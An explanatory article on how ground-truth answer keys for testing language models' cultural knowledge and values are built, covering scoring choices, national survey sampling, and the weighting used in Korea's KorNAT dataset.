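# Building ground-truth datasets for evaluating AI systems' cultural knowledge and values

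## What counts as a correct answer about a culture

Cultural evaluation of AI systems tests what a system knows about how people in some part of the world live, and how closely its answers match their values. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly from English text. It usually uses a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning a reply earns the point only if it equals the reference answer.

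An item is one question with its reference answer. The reference answers together make up the answer key, which many papers call the ground truth. Bean and colleagues point out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set that somebody could have written, so a score on a few hundred questions about food and holidays is useful mainly as a guide to how a system would do on the rest of that set.

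Anyone can find and fix a mistake in an arithmetic answer key by reading the question carefully and redoing the sum. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reprints a problem in which Allan brings five balloons to the park, Jake brings six, and Jake then buys three more there. The question is how many Jake brought. The key had 9, but the answer is 6, as a reader in any country can confirm. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, and that revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second.

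"What do people eat at a wedding?" has no answer until someone specifies which people. Someone then has to ask those people, observe them, or rely on a writer who did, and the people may well disagree among themselves. An odd entry in the answer key could be a typing error or an accurate report of a custom in one valley, and a reader can't tell which from the wording of the question.

A cultural answer key needs a target population, the group whose knowledge or values it should represent. People supply the answers either as respondents, who answer a survey for themselves, or as annotators, who write, answer or judge items on behalf of the dataset and often have to speak for others. The same person could answer differently in each role. For example, a vegetarian in Argentina might report as a respondent that she never eats beef, and as an annotator that wedding guests are served beef.

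*KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024), a set of 150 situations from Filipino life, relies on this second kind of judgment. In one situation, a grandmother holds out her hand to a nine-year-old at a family reunion, and the child should press it to the forehead, not shake it. The researchers asked three native speakers who had not worked on the dataset to pick what an average Filipino would do. Their answers matched the dataset's key 89.1% of the time on average. The researchers had expected some mismatches, since people's own beliefs influence their idea of the average person.

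### One question, three answer keys

Suppose researchers building a dataset ask 100 residents of an invented country, "What is the main dish at a wedding?", and 45 say lamb, 35 chicken and 20 fish. Whether a model that answers "chicken" is right depends on what the researchers do with those 100 answers.

They might keep only the most common answer, in which case the key is "lamb" and the model scores 0. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition on everyday knowledge across 33 pairings of language and culture, built its multiple-choice questions this way. The correct option was the answer that got the most votes from local people, and each of the four options represented a different country or region. Local annotators had to flag for removal any question where a second option would also have been right. The format therefore leaves much of the local disagreement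 out of the test.

Or the makers might accept every answer that residents gave. The key is then the set of lamb, chicken and fish, and the model scores 1. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that the SemEval competition extended, put each question to five local people, who could give up to three answers each, and counted a model's reply as correct if it was among them. (Whether "roast lamb" and "lamb stew" are one answer or two is a separate decision.) An accepted set depends heavily on how many people contribute to it. A fifth of the invented country serves fish, so if five residents picked at random each named one dish, the chance that nobody would mention fish is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. A model that replied "fish" would then be marked wrong.

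The third possibility is to use the shares themselves (0.45, 0.35 and 0.20) as the key. This is called a response distribution, and a model is scored by how far its own shares are from it. One simple measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A model that always replies "chicken" has shares of 0, 1 and 0, so its distance is ½(0.45 + 0.65 + 0.20) = 0.65, and its score, one minus the distance, is 0.35. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied this kind of key to 2,556 questions from two international survey programmes. They compared each country's shares with the probabilities the model gave to each option, using one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as the score. On the wedding item, that score is 0.33 (with base-2 logarithms), so the choice of measure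 matters less here than the choice of key.

Two more imaginary models make the difference plainer.

| Model's replies | One correct answer (lamb) | Accepted set | Response distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chicken" | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Always "lamb" | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Lamb 45%, chicken 35%, fish 20% of the time | 0.45 on average | 1 | 1 |

The model that reproduces the country's habits exactly gets full marks against the distribution. Against the single answer it gets less than half marks, and scores lower than a model that always answers "lamb". The accepted set does not distinguish between any of the models. Each of these keys is reasonable for some uses. Any common answer helps someone who wants to know what to expect at a wedding next week, while a researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents needs the full distribution.

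*Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) classified 105 datasets, mainly by their scoring metrics, and found that 97.1% target the dominant pattern in a group rather than the variation within it. Even researchers who start from surveys often keep only the most frequent response, which discards the minority answers. In BLEnD, on average only 3.16 of the five annotators supported the most popular answer to a question, even on topics such as snacks and school sports. The loss can be larger on political questions. Durmus and colleagues cite a survey question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Their model put 1.35% on the economy, while 41.2% of the Americans, 48.67% of the Turks and 83.08% of the Russians surveyed chose it. A one-answer key would catch the error about Russia but would not measure how far the model was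 from the American responses.

### Knowing a value and expressing it

The wedding dish is cultural knowledge, meaning what people in a place know or do. Cultural values are what they approve of. Montalan and colleagues sort their Filipino items roughly this way, with 41 under shared knowledge and 109 under ethics. One situation often involves both. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) presents a scenario from Thailand in which a colleague has just shown a project plan with several errors. The practice is to avoid direct criticism, and the value behind it is that one should not harm or offend others. The reference answer is to point out the errors indirectly.

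A question about values, such as "Is divorce wrong?", may have no answer that everyone would accept. But there is a correct answer to how people in Jordan respond to that question in a survey. Researchers can use the survey responses in two ways. They can ask a model to predict them, which tests its knowledge about values, or they can ask the model for its own view and measure how closely it matches the Jordanian responses.

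*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) showed that how closely a model's answers match a country's views depends on how the question is put. The study used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics. It put them to four models in several ways and measured the distance to the real answers in 13 combinations of language and country, on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5.4 answered in English with no country mentioned, the average distance was 0.343. It was 0.336 when the prompt stated that the user came from the country in question, and 0.270 when the prompt asked how someone from that country would answer. The model matched local views more closely when asked to forecast them than when asked the questions directly, even if it had been told the user's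 country.

Not all of the remaining 0.270 reflects ignorance. Each reply was a single option, while the human answers formed a distribution, so the distance cannot reach zero wherever people disagree. On the wedding item, for example, always answering "lamb" leaves a distance of 0.55, and no single dish does better. Forecasting came closest for three of the four models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better at it than when it played a local person. A gap between a model's forecast and its own answer is not automatically a fault. A Jordanian who asks a chatbot for its opinion may not want to hear the average Jordanian's, and Wedgwood and colleagues deliberately take no position on when a model should match the population's answers.

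The same thing happens with factual knowledge. When Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it replied orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, where most are green, it replied green (*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*). *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models inferred a user's background almost perfectly from a few hints in the conversation, but did worse when they had to answer in the units that person would use.

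Arif and colleagues found that, with the country named, three models picked the documented behaviour from two options in 75.6% to 87.3% of cases, but gave advice in line with it in only 58.2% to 74.5% when they wrote freely. Some of this gap between recognising and producing a correct answer comes from the format, since random guessing gets half of the two-option questions right and there is no equivalent baseline for free writing.

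Even when models are asked directly about different cultures, their knowledge is limited. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper in various settings. The predicted differences between societies were on average less than half the size of the measured ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter about which behaviours, with correlations with the survey averaging between .23 and .33. When no society was named, the models' ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to their own predictions for the United States, which were not especially close to what surveyed Americans said.

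A forecast can also overestimate how common a view is. When Durmus and colleagues asked their 2023 model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable". About 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that answer, the same share as among Americans.

### The country as a stand-in

All these examples take the country as the unit of culture, as do most datasets built for testing. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) calls this the norm in the field. Of the 105 datasets that Wu and colleagues examined, 80 define their group by region and 61 by language, with some doing both. Among the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* (2026), by contrast, 72.8% use language as the main stand-in for culture and 22.2% use geography. This is probably because *CultureMINE* also covers work on improving language systems, and people who build such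 systems tend to organise their work by language.

The reasons for using country to define a culture are mostly practical. International surveys sample and publish results by country, recruitment platforms can filter people by it, and it is easy to name in a prompt. Language is a poor substitute when several societies share one. In BLEnD, GPT-4 scored 31.63 percentage points lower on questions about North Korea than on those about South Korea, though both sets were in Korean.

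An answer key set at the country level marks valid variation within the country as error. Wu and colleagues give the example of food in Singapore, where a key that follows the majority leaves out Malay and Indian dishes and marks a model wrong for naming one. Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that averaging within a country hides significant variability, but defend it as a necessary simplifying assumption. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) sets out anthropologists' more fundamental objections to the practice. Some datasets go below the national level. Myung and colleagues collected separate answers for West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. The answers from West Java were among the closest to those from Indonesia as a whole, while Northern Nigeria shared unusually few answers with several other places.

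After choosing a population, dataset builders can get its answers in three ways. They can use national surveys, in which respondents answer for themselves and the share who chose each answer becomes the answer key. They can recruit local annotators and experts to write questions, answer them and judge the replies. Or they can use co-design, in which the people concerned help decide what the test asks. For example, 17 Filipinos in focus groups told the KALAHI team that the best advice depends on whether the person asking is rich or poor, and the team rewrote its prompts to include that.

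## Answer keys taken from existing national surveys

Survey organisations have asked people in many countries about their beliefs and values for decades, so researchers can often take an answer key on those subjects from published results. Many of these keys come from two programmes, the World Values Survey (WVS) and one run by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation. The WVS began in 1981, has covered more than 120 societies and runs about every five years. Pew has carried out more than 800,000 interviews in over 110 countries outside the United States, according to its *International Surveys*.

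### How the surveys draw their samples

Both programmes aim for a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. In the WVS's seventh wave (2017–2022), the target population was everyone aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. Few countries have a complete list of these people that researchers can use, so most teams select places first and then narrow down to individuals.

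The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in México* describes a fairly typical case from 2018. The team sorted a list of 68,364 electoral sections into urban, rural and mixed strata, which are groups sampled separately so that none is missed by chance. They then drew 496 sections across all 32 federal entities. Within each section, interviewers selected blocks, then households, then one adult per household, and they spoke to 1,741 people in all. They did two to six interviews per section, compared with the usual 10 to 15 in Mexican polls. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so another interview in the same section adds less information than one in a new section.

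The refusal rate during fieldwork was 58%, and interviewers could replace people who refused or whom they couldn't reach. The team weighted the results by sex, age and education, but such weighting can't show whether the people who refused hold different values from those who agreed to talk.

Pew's survey of religion in India needed a more complicated design because an ordinary national sample would have contained too few people from the smaller religions. The designers divided the country into 30 strata and drew 138 clusters of districts (Sahgal, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Appendix A*). They usually took six subdistricts from each cluster and four villages or city blocks from each subdistrict. Interviewers then walked from a random starting point, called at homes at a fixed interval to select twelve households, and used a tablet to pick one adult in each. Places with many Muslims, Christians,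 Sikhs, Buddhists or Jains were more likely to be selected. For example, Mansahi and Sameli, two subdistricts in Bihar, each have about 84,000 people, but Mansahi was more likely to be selected because 44% of its people are Muslim, compared with 9% in Sameli. Weights then reduced the influence of the extra interviews on the national figures.

Pew interviewed 29,999 people for its survey of India, with a response rate of 86%. An answer key for India built on this survey leaves out the Kashmir Valley, where access and safety problems forced Pew to move 480 planned interviews elsewhere, and the states of Sikkim and Manipur, where the pandemic stopped fieldwork.

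Most national samples are far smaller. Pew usually plans for at least 1,000 interviews per country. The WVS requires at least 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as Brazil. These minimums refer to the effective sample size, which is the size of an unweighted sample that would be as precise as the weighted one, so a team with very uneven weights has to interview more people. Even a simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

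Surveys also differ in how they collect answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design*, Pew has historically conducted about two-thirds of its international polls face to face and the rest mainly by telephone. Most WVS interviews are face to face, but the New Zealand team mailed its questionnaire. South Koreans answered the WVS in person and Pew's questions about religion by mobile phone. People may be franker on paper than in front of a stranger, so part of the difference between two countries' answer keys may come from how the answers were collected.

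### From a survey question to an item

A multiple-choice survey question needs little work to become a test item. Durmus and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, which takes 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the WVS. For each country, they calculate the response distribution as the share of people answering the question who chose each option. The formula omits the survey's weights, so every respondent counts equally. They then give the model the same question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each one.

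The answer options given to a model can differ from those read to survey respondents, which slightly changes the question. The Global Attitudes question on sex between unmarried adults offers three choices: morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. The model's list had a fourth, "Depends on the situation", and the model gave that option 67.3% of its probability when the prompt named no country. Under the questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (2024), interviewers do not read "depends" aloud and record it only when a respondent brings it up. If the Global Attitudes question worked the same way, interviewers never read respondents the option that the model rated most probable.

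The similarity score compares the model's shares with the country's. Call the country's shares P and the model's Q, and let M be their average, option by option. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where Σ means a sum over the options, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Durmus and colleagues' score is one minus the distance, averaged over the questions for which the country has data. Comparing each distribution with the average M keeps the formula from dividing by zero when a model gives some option no probability at all.

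One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent this. In Turkey, 57% said the government should be able to prevent it. Suppose that 36% chose free speech, that 7% didn't know or refused to answer, and that a model assigns all its probability to the government option.

| Option | Turkey (P) | Model (Q) | Average (M) | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
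|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People may say it | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.360 | 0 |
| Government may prevent it | 0.57 | 1 | 0.785 | −0.263 | 0.349 |
| Don't know or refused | 0.07 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.349 |

The divergence is ½(0.167 + 0.349) = 0.258, the distance is its square root, 0.508, and the score is 0.49. So the model loses about half the marks even though it picked the most popular answer. If it had put everything on free speech, it would have scored 0.34. A less certain model, with 20% on free speech, 75% on the government and 5% on "don't know", would score 0.84.

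Durmus and colleagues' model confidently chose the government when they asked in English how someone from Turkey would reply, and just as confidently chose free speech when they asked in Turkish. Across the dataset, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages. Some of the distance between the model's answers and people's answers probably reflects overconfidence, since models trained on human feedback tend to concentrate their probability on fewer options.

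Comparisons between countries need care because not every country was asked the same questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 country-question pairs. Each question covers about 14 countries on average, so one country's average can be based on quite different questions from another's.

The score also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country answers "agree strongly" on a four-point scale. A model that always outputs "agree" and a model that always outputs "disagree strongly" both get zero. Some researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match. Dividing this distance by the scale's three steps and subtracting the result from one gives the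 first model 0.67 and the second 0. This works only for options with a natural order, so it can't be used for a list of religions, for example.

### What a majority answer leaves out

If researchers kept only the most common response to the Turkish question, the key would be "the government", just as it would be if 95% of people had chosen that response.

A majority key can also be unstable. When respondents in Turkey had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, just under half chose the economy. Which answer was most common depends on how the rest split between democracy and "don't know", and a second survey of 1,000 people could reverse the order by chance. A model would then go from right to wrong without changing its answer. If the key is the response distribution instead, a three-point shift between two such surveys changes it by a Jensen–Shannon distance of less than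 0.03. If the economy was the most common answer, Turkey would also have the same majority key as Russia, where the share choosing the economy was 34 points higher.

National surveys also record who gave each answer, so researchers can build separate keys for women and men, or for Hindus and Muslims. Of the 105 datasets that Wu and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only 13 define a group by gender and only eight by religion. Each group's sample has to be large enough, which is why Pew made a special effort to survey enough members of India's smaller religions.

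### An audit of religion in 12 Asian countries and territories

Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues (2026) took the answer keys for *Mind the Gap* from three surveys in which Pew interviewed a total of 53,511 people in India, five places in East Asia (counting Vietnam) and six countries in South and Southeast Asia. They applied Pew's weights to get each response distribution, and put the questions to several models in English and in local languages. Their primary measures are the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which both measure how far apart two distributions are. They also report the Wasserstein-based score, which they call representativeness.

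On representativeness, GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on questions that mention religion. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. The researchers conclude that models represent public opinion well on general matters and consistently fail on religion, but the numbers support a weaker claim. The non-religious scores are identical to those for government and politics, both models' best category in a finer breakdown, so an average over all non-religious questions should be lower. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographics (88.8%) than on religion, and Gemini did worse on a mixed group of other questions (89.5%). Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, religious questions were no harder than non-religious ones for GPT-4o-Mini and slightly easier for Gemini.

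The effect of language is clearer in examples with smaller models. With Gemma-3, switching from English to Sinhala lowered the divergence from Sri Lankan opinion on religious questions from 0.47 to 0.32. Llama-3.2's divergence in Taiwan fell only from 0.88 to 0.81 with Chinese prompts, still close to the maximum of 1. The paper calls these figures divergences in one place and distances in another. In the Turkish example, the divergence was 0.26 and the distance was 0.51, so the audit's numbers can't safely be compared with those from GlobalOpinionQA.

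### Individual respondents as the key

Survey files contain a row for every respondent, so a model can be tested on how well it predicts one person's answers. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with the International Social Survey Programme, a yearly survey that covers a different topic each time. The full dataset has 481,629 respondents from more than 30 countries. The version used for most tests has 555 questions and 5,000 respondents, 500 for each of ten topics. The model reads a respondent's profile, such as that of a 31-year-old Australian woman with a partner and no religion, and answers as that person. It scores a point only when it picks the same option as the respondent.

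The tested models were right 30–40% of the time on average, compared with 22% for random guessing. The best, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, reached 38.52%, and GPT-4o reached 38.51%. Accuracy was generally lower for respondents from Africa than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania.

These scores are hard to judge because the highest achievable score is unknown. Two women with the same profile can disagree, so no model could reach 100%. If 57% of people with some profile chose one option, a perfect forecaster would be right 57% of the time on that question. Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. On the Turkish question, it would be right a third of the time, while always choosing the most common answer would be right 57% of the time. Comparing the models with that second baseline would show whether they learn anything from a profile beyond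 the country's usual answer.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned individual survey answers into training data. They started from a combined file of the WVS and its European counterpart, with 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and selected 100 people in each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept questions about what people ought to do or value, and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. A language model then read each person's profile and answers and wrote realistic dilemmas, each with one reply the person would prefer and one they would not. A second step made the replies longer and more like a chatbot's. The resulting dataset has about 500,000 preference examples, which developers can use to train a model towards a country's values.

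The generated examples preserved much of the information in the survey. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the original answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated examples, compared with 20% by chance. But a sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points on any one question. Matching on sex, age and education doesn't remove this error, since people who share those traits also disagree.

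To test whether training on these examples worked, the researchers used another answer key, GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies, published in 2004. Training reduced the average error against GLOBE's country scores by up to 27.7%. GLOBE is independent of the training data, but it covers only managers from a generation ago. The researchers also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two replies was more typical of their country's values, and they favoured the trained models' replies. These people were shown only prompts on which an automated score had found the largest differences, so the result doesn't show how often people would notice a change in everyday use.

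### Fixed topics, old answers and published results

An answer key taken from a survey can cover only what its designers chose to ask. Pew's contractors did consult people before the India survey, running 22 focus groups to find topics and 56 cognitive interviews to test whether the questions made sense. In the WVS's eighth wave, national teams can add up to 40 questions of their own. These questions are useful for a dataset about one country, but they can't be used to compare it with places where they weren't asked.

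Survey answers also go out of date. The WVS's Mexican data come from the first half of 2018, and SocioBench's questions on family and gender roles come from 2012. The dates given in a paper can make the data look more recent than they are. Shankar and colleagues write that data collection finished in 2021 for the India survey and in 2024 for the other two. But interviews ended in March 2020 for the India survey, in September 2023 for the East Asia survey, and by September 2022 for the third, Pew Research Center's *Buddhism, Islam and Religious Pluralism in South and Southeast Asia*.

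New survey waves are the usual remedy for outdated answer keys. The WVS began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. When two waves contain the same question, a researcher can measure how far a country's answers moved between them. If they moved by 0.1, a model that is 0.1 away from the old key may match the country's current answers.

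Survey organizations publish their questions alongside the response percentages, and language models are trained on web pages, so a model's training data may include the answers. How much this raises scores is unknown. It seems not to have helped Durmus and colleagues' model with Russian views on unmarried sex, where its forecast was off by more than 40 points. Learning from Pew's tables is fine if the goal is for a model to know Russian opinion, but a high score would then be weak evidence that it can answer questions no survey has included. WVS national teams get new data before the public does, so testing models in that interval would avoid most of the problem.

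### When a question measures different things

Comparing countries on a survey question assumes measurement invariance, the property that the question measures the same thing in every population asked. Questions about religious identity cause trouble in East Asia. In Pew's 2023 survey, the share of adults who said they had no religion ranged from 27% in Taiwan to 61% in Hong Kong, as Religion News Service reported. Yet among these people, at least four in ten believe in God or unseen beings, and half or more leave offerings for dead ancestors. The John Templeton Foundation's *East Asians Upend a Western Understanding of Religious Life* warns that a reader with Western assumptions could easily misunderstand the identity figures. (The foundation helped to pay for the research.)

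This evidence is descriptive. A formal test would check whether people who are equally religious by a wider set of measures answer the identity question the same way in each place. Still, the evidence is enough to show that "no religion" is a poor measure for ranking countries by how religious they are.

The same item can remain a fair test of forecasting. If 61% of adults in Hong Kong say they have no religion, a model that predicts 61% is right about what they say, whatever they mean by it. The trouble starts when a researcher treats the model's own answer, or the gap between two countries, as a measure of religiosity. Durmus and colleagues raise a similar doubt about models, since nobody designed these surveys for them, and a model's answer may not reflect anything like a person's belief. (Models' survey answers can also change with the layout of the prompt.)

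Pew responded by asking about belief and practice as well as identity, and by taking care over translation. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies*, translators had to use the most generic word for "god" in each language and avoid terms that belong to one religion. Shankar and colleagues hired new translators because the public data files gave the questions only in English. Those translators agreed well with one another, but they could have agreed on a different word from Pew's. If their Vietnamese version used a term for the Christian God, the model would be given a different question from the one people in Vietnam heard.

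## Running a new national survey and weighting its respondents

Researchers who want an answer key for the issues a country is currently debating have to run their own survey. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) did this for South Korea. It collected answers from 6,174 people to 4,000 multiple-choice questions on social issues and used those answers as the key.

KorNAT also has 6,000 questions on common knowledge, which needed no survey. Workers wrote them from textbooks and study guides for the Korean GED, a school-equivalency exam. Each question has one right answer, and a model needs 60% to pass, the same as a person taking the exam. More than a quarter of these questions are about mathematics and science, which have little to do with Korea.

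### From news keywords to survey questions

Lee and colleagues began with 1,644 keywords. They took 125 of them, such as "newlyweds" and "disabled", from a research firm's monthly reports on social conflict and from an earlier dataset about social groups in Korea. The other 1,519, such as "Bitcoin" and "general strike", were among the most frequent words in Korean news between August 2022 and July 2023.

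For each keyword, the team collected about eight news articles. They gave each article separately to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and told it to write ten yes-or-no questions. That would make about 130,000 drafts, far more than the benchmark needed. Thirty-four college graduates edited questions in a first round, and seven of them, chosen for their diligence, checked the results in a second. Each question had to be clear, stick to one theme and concern a current issue in South Korea.

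Some of the finished questions are more specific than those international surveys usually ask. One describes a drunk driver who killed a nine-year-old and got seven years in prison after the court took his blood cancer into account, then asks whether it is appropriate to reduce a sentence because of a chronic illness. Another asks whether the government should publish the movements of mpox patients, as it did for people with Covid-19.

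The drafting rules probably affected the answers. Editors had to phrase every question positively, and respondents chose from five options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever is put to them, so the key may overstate support. Some questions are also about facts, such as whether the national pension fund lost 8.22% in 2022 because it had invested too aggressively. Agreeing with that shows what someone believes about the fund but little about their values.

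*From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a dataset of open-ended questions based on Korean school curricula. It objects that KorNAT's questions are closed-ended and not necessarily the kind people ask language models.

### Recruiting and checking the respondents

The survey ran online in December 2023. Lee and colleagues divided adults into ten groups, five age bands for each sex, and collected about 22 answers to every question from each group. This is a quota sample, in which researchers recruit set numbers of people with certain traits but do not select them at random. Nobody answered all 4,000 questions. The average respondent answered 152, and each question received about 219 answers.

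Older people were harder to recruit, so the team paid people over 60 about 340 won per question, more than twice the rate for people in their twenties and thirties, and let them answer more questions. Men over 60 answered 290 questions each on average, compared with 98 for women in their twenties. The key therefore relies on 708 people to represent everyone over 60, and each of them influenced a large part of it.

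The team included trap questions to catch careless respondents. For example, they asked whether respondents were familiar with every type of grasshopper in the world, and told anyone who wasn't to choose "strongly disagree". They discarded all answers from anyone who got a trap question wrong. They also asked about one issue several times in different words, and excluded everyone with three or more answers that didn't match the most common one. Finally, they excluded anyone who hadn't seen at least one trap question and three of these repeated questions.

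The appendix lists ten versions of the repeated question (the main text mentions 100). All are about a government decision to remove "killer questions", which favour students with private tutoring, from the college entrance exam. Nine versions ask whether the decision makes education fairer, but the tenth asks whether it is right. A careful respondent could answer the tenth differently, because they might think the decision is right but won't make education fairer. The rule allows two mismatches, so seeing the tenth version once would not have disqualified anyone by itself.

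### Weighting by age and sex

The respondents did not match the population. Women made up 63% of them, and people over 60 made up 11.47%, compared with 19.96% of the population. The usual correction is a post-stratification weight, which is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For people over 60, it is

19.96 / 11.47 = 1.74

so each of their answers counts as 1.74 answers. Women in their thirties were 8.54% of the population and 15.40% of the respondents, so their weight is 0.55. These weights depend only on who a person is, whereas cultural consensus theory gives more weight to people whose answers agree with the group's.

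Lee and colleagues then applied a second weight because some groups answered more questions than others. For each question, they divided the number of respondents in a group by the number of answers the group gave. Suppose each of the ten groups gave 22 answers to a question, so the two groups over 60 gave 44 of the 220. The second weight for those two groups is 708 / 44 = 16.1, which is 0.57 times the average across all respondents, 6,174 / 220 = 28.1.

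Multiplying the two gives 1.74 × 0.57, or about 1. People over 60 were scarce among the respondents, but because of the quotas they still gave a fifth of the answers to each question, which matches their share of the population. The same calculation for all ten groups gives combined weights between about 0.8 and 1.2. The team therefore made most of the correction for age and sex by setting quotas, before calculating any weights.

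### Multiplying weights and raking

The team also weighted respondents by education, region and income. The final weight of an answer is the product of five numbers:

weight = (age and sex) × (answers to this question) × education × region × income

They then rescaled the weighted answers to each question so that the shares added up to one.

Multiplying separate weights works well only if the traits are unrelated. Suppose 60 of a survey's 100 respondents are women and 60 have a degree, while the population is 50% women and 40% graduates. The weights are 0.83 for women, 1.25 for men, 0.67 for graduates and 1.5 for everyone else. The third column of the table shows the products of the sex and education weights.

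| Group | Respondents | Weights multiplied | Weights from raking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Women without a degree | 20 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Men with a degree | 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Men without a degree | 20 | 1.88 | 1.71 |

With the multiplied weights, women make up 46.6% of the sample, below the 50% target. In this sample, women are more likely than men to have a degree, so the education weights reduce their share again after the sex weights have corrected it.

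Raking avoids this by adjusting the sample to each population total in turn and repeating the cycle. A researcher first scales the sample so that half of it is women. Adjusting for education then lowers the share of women to 46.9%, so the researcher adjusts for sex again, then for education, and so on. The corrections quickly get smaller, and after a few rounds the sample matches both totals. The resulting weights are in the last column.

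Raking needs only the totals for each trait, while the alternative is to weight every combination of traits separately. KorNAT's categories of age, sex, education, region and income would make 3,900 combinations, far more than the 219 answers to a question could fill. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) addresses the general problem of choosing weights so that a sample's averages match known ones. Its test case is a deliberately skewed sample of 10,000 responses to an American health survey. Women make up 41.2% of the sample, compared with 54.8% of the full data.

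### What large weights cost

Weighting can make a sample match the population, but large weights let a few people decide the result. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of respondents when all the weights are equal, and is close to one when one person has nearly all the weight.

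KorNAT's income weights show how far it can fall. The last column of this table assumes that the 219 people who answered a question had the same mix of incomes as the whole sample.

| Annual income (million won) | Share of population | Share of respondents | Weight | Answers out of 219 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 29.2% | 67.4% | 0.44 | 148 |
| 30–50 | 20.5% | 21.7% | 0.97 | 47 |
| 50–70 | 16.1% | 6.5% | 2.54 | 14 |
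| 70–100 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 4.71 | 8 |
| Over 100 | 17.8% | 0.9% | 19.40 | 2 |

The weights add up to 222.75 and their squares to 1,093, so the effective sample size is 222.75² / 1,093, or about 45. Two respondents account for 17% of the total weight. If both strongly agree with a statement, the key will show at least 17% of South Koreans strongly agreeing.

Part of this correction may be a mistake. Far fewer than one in six South Korean adults earn more than 100 million won, so the population figures probably describe household income. If respondents reported their own income, the weight of 19.40 mostly corrects for the difference between personal and household income.

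The education weights are also a problem. People with only elementary schooling were 2.34% of the population and 0.55% of respondents, which gives a weight of 4.3, but Lee and colleagues list it as 22.74. With the listed weights, an answer from a man over 60 with elementary schooling in the Jeolla region counts about 80 times as much as one from a woman in her thirties with a four-year degree in Seoul, even if both have low incomes.

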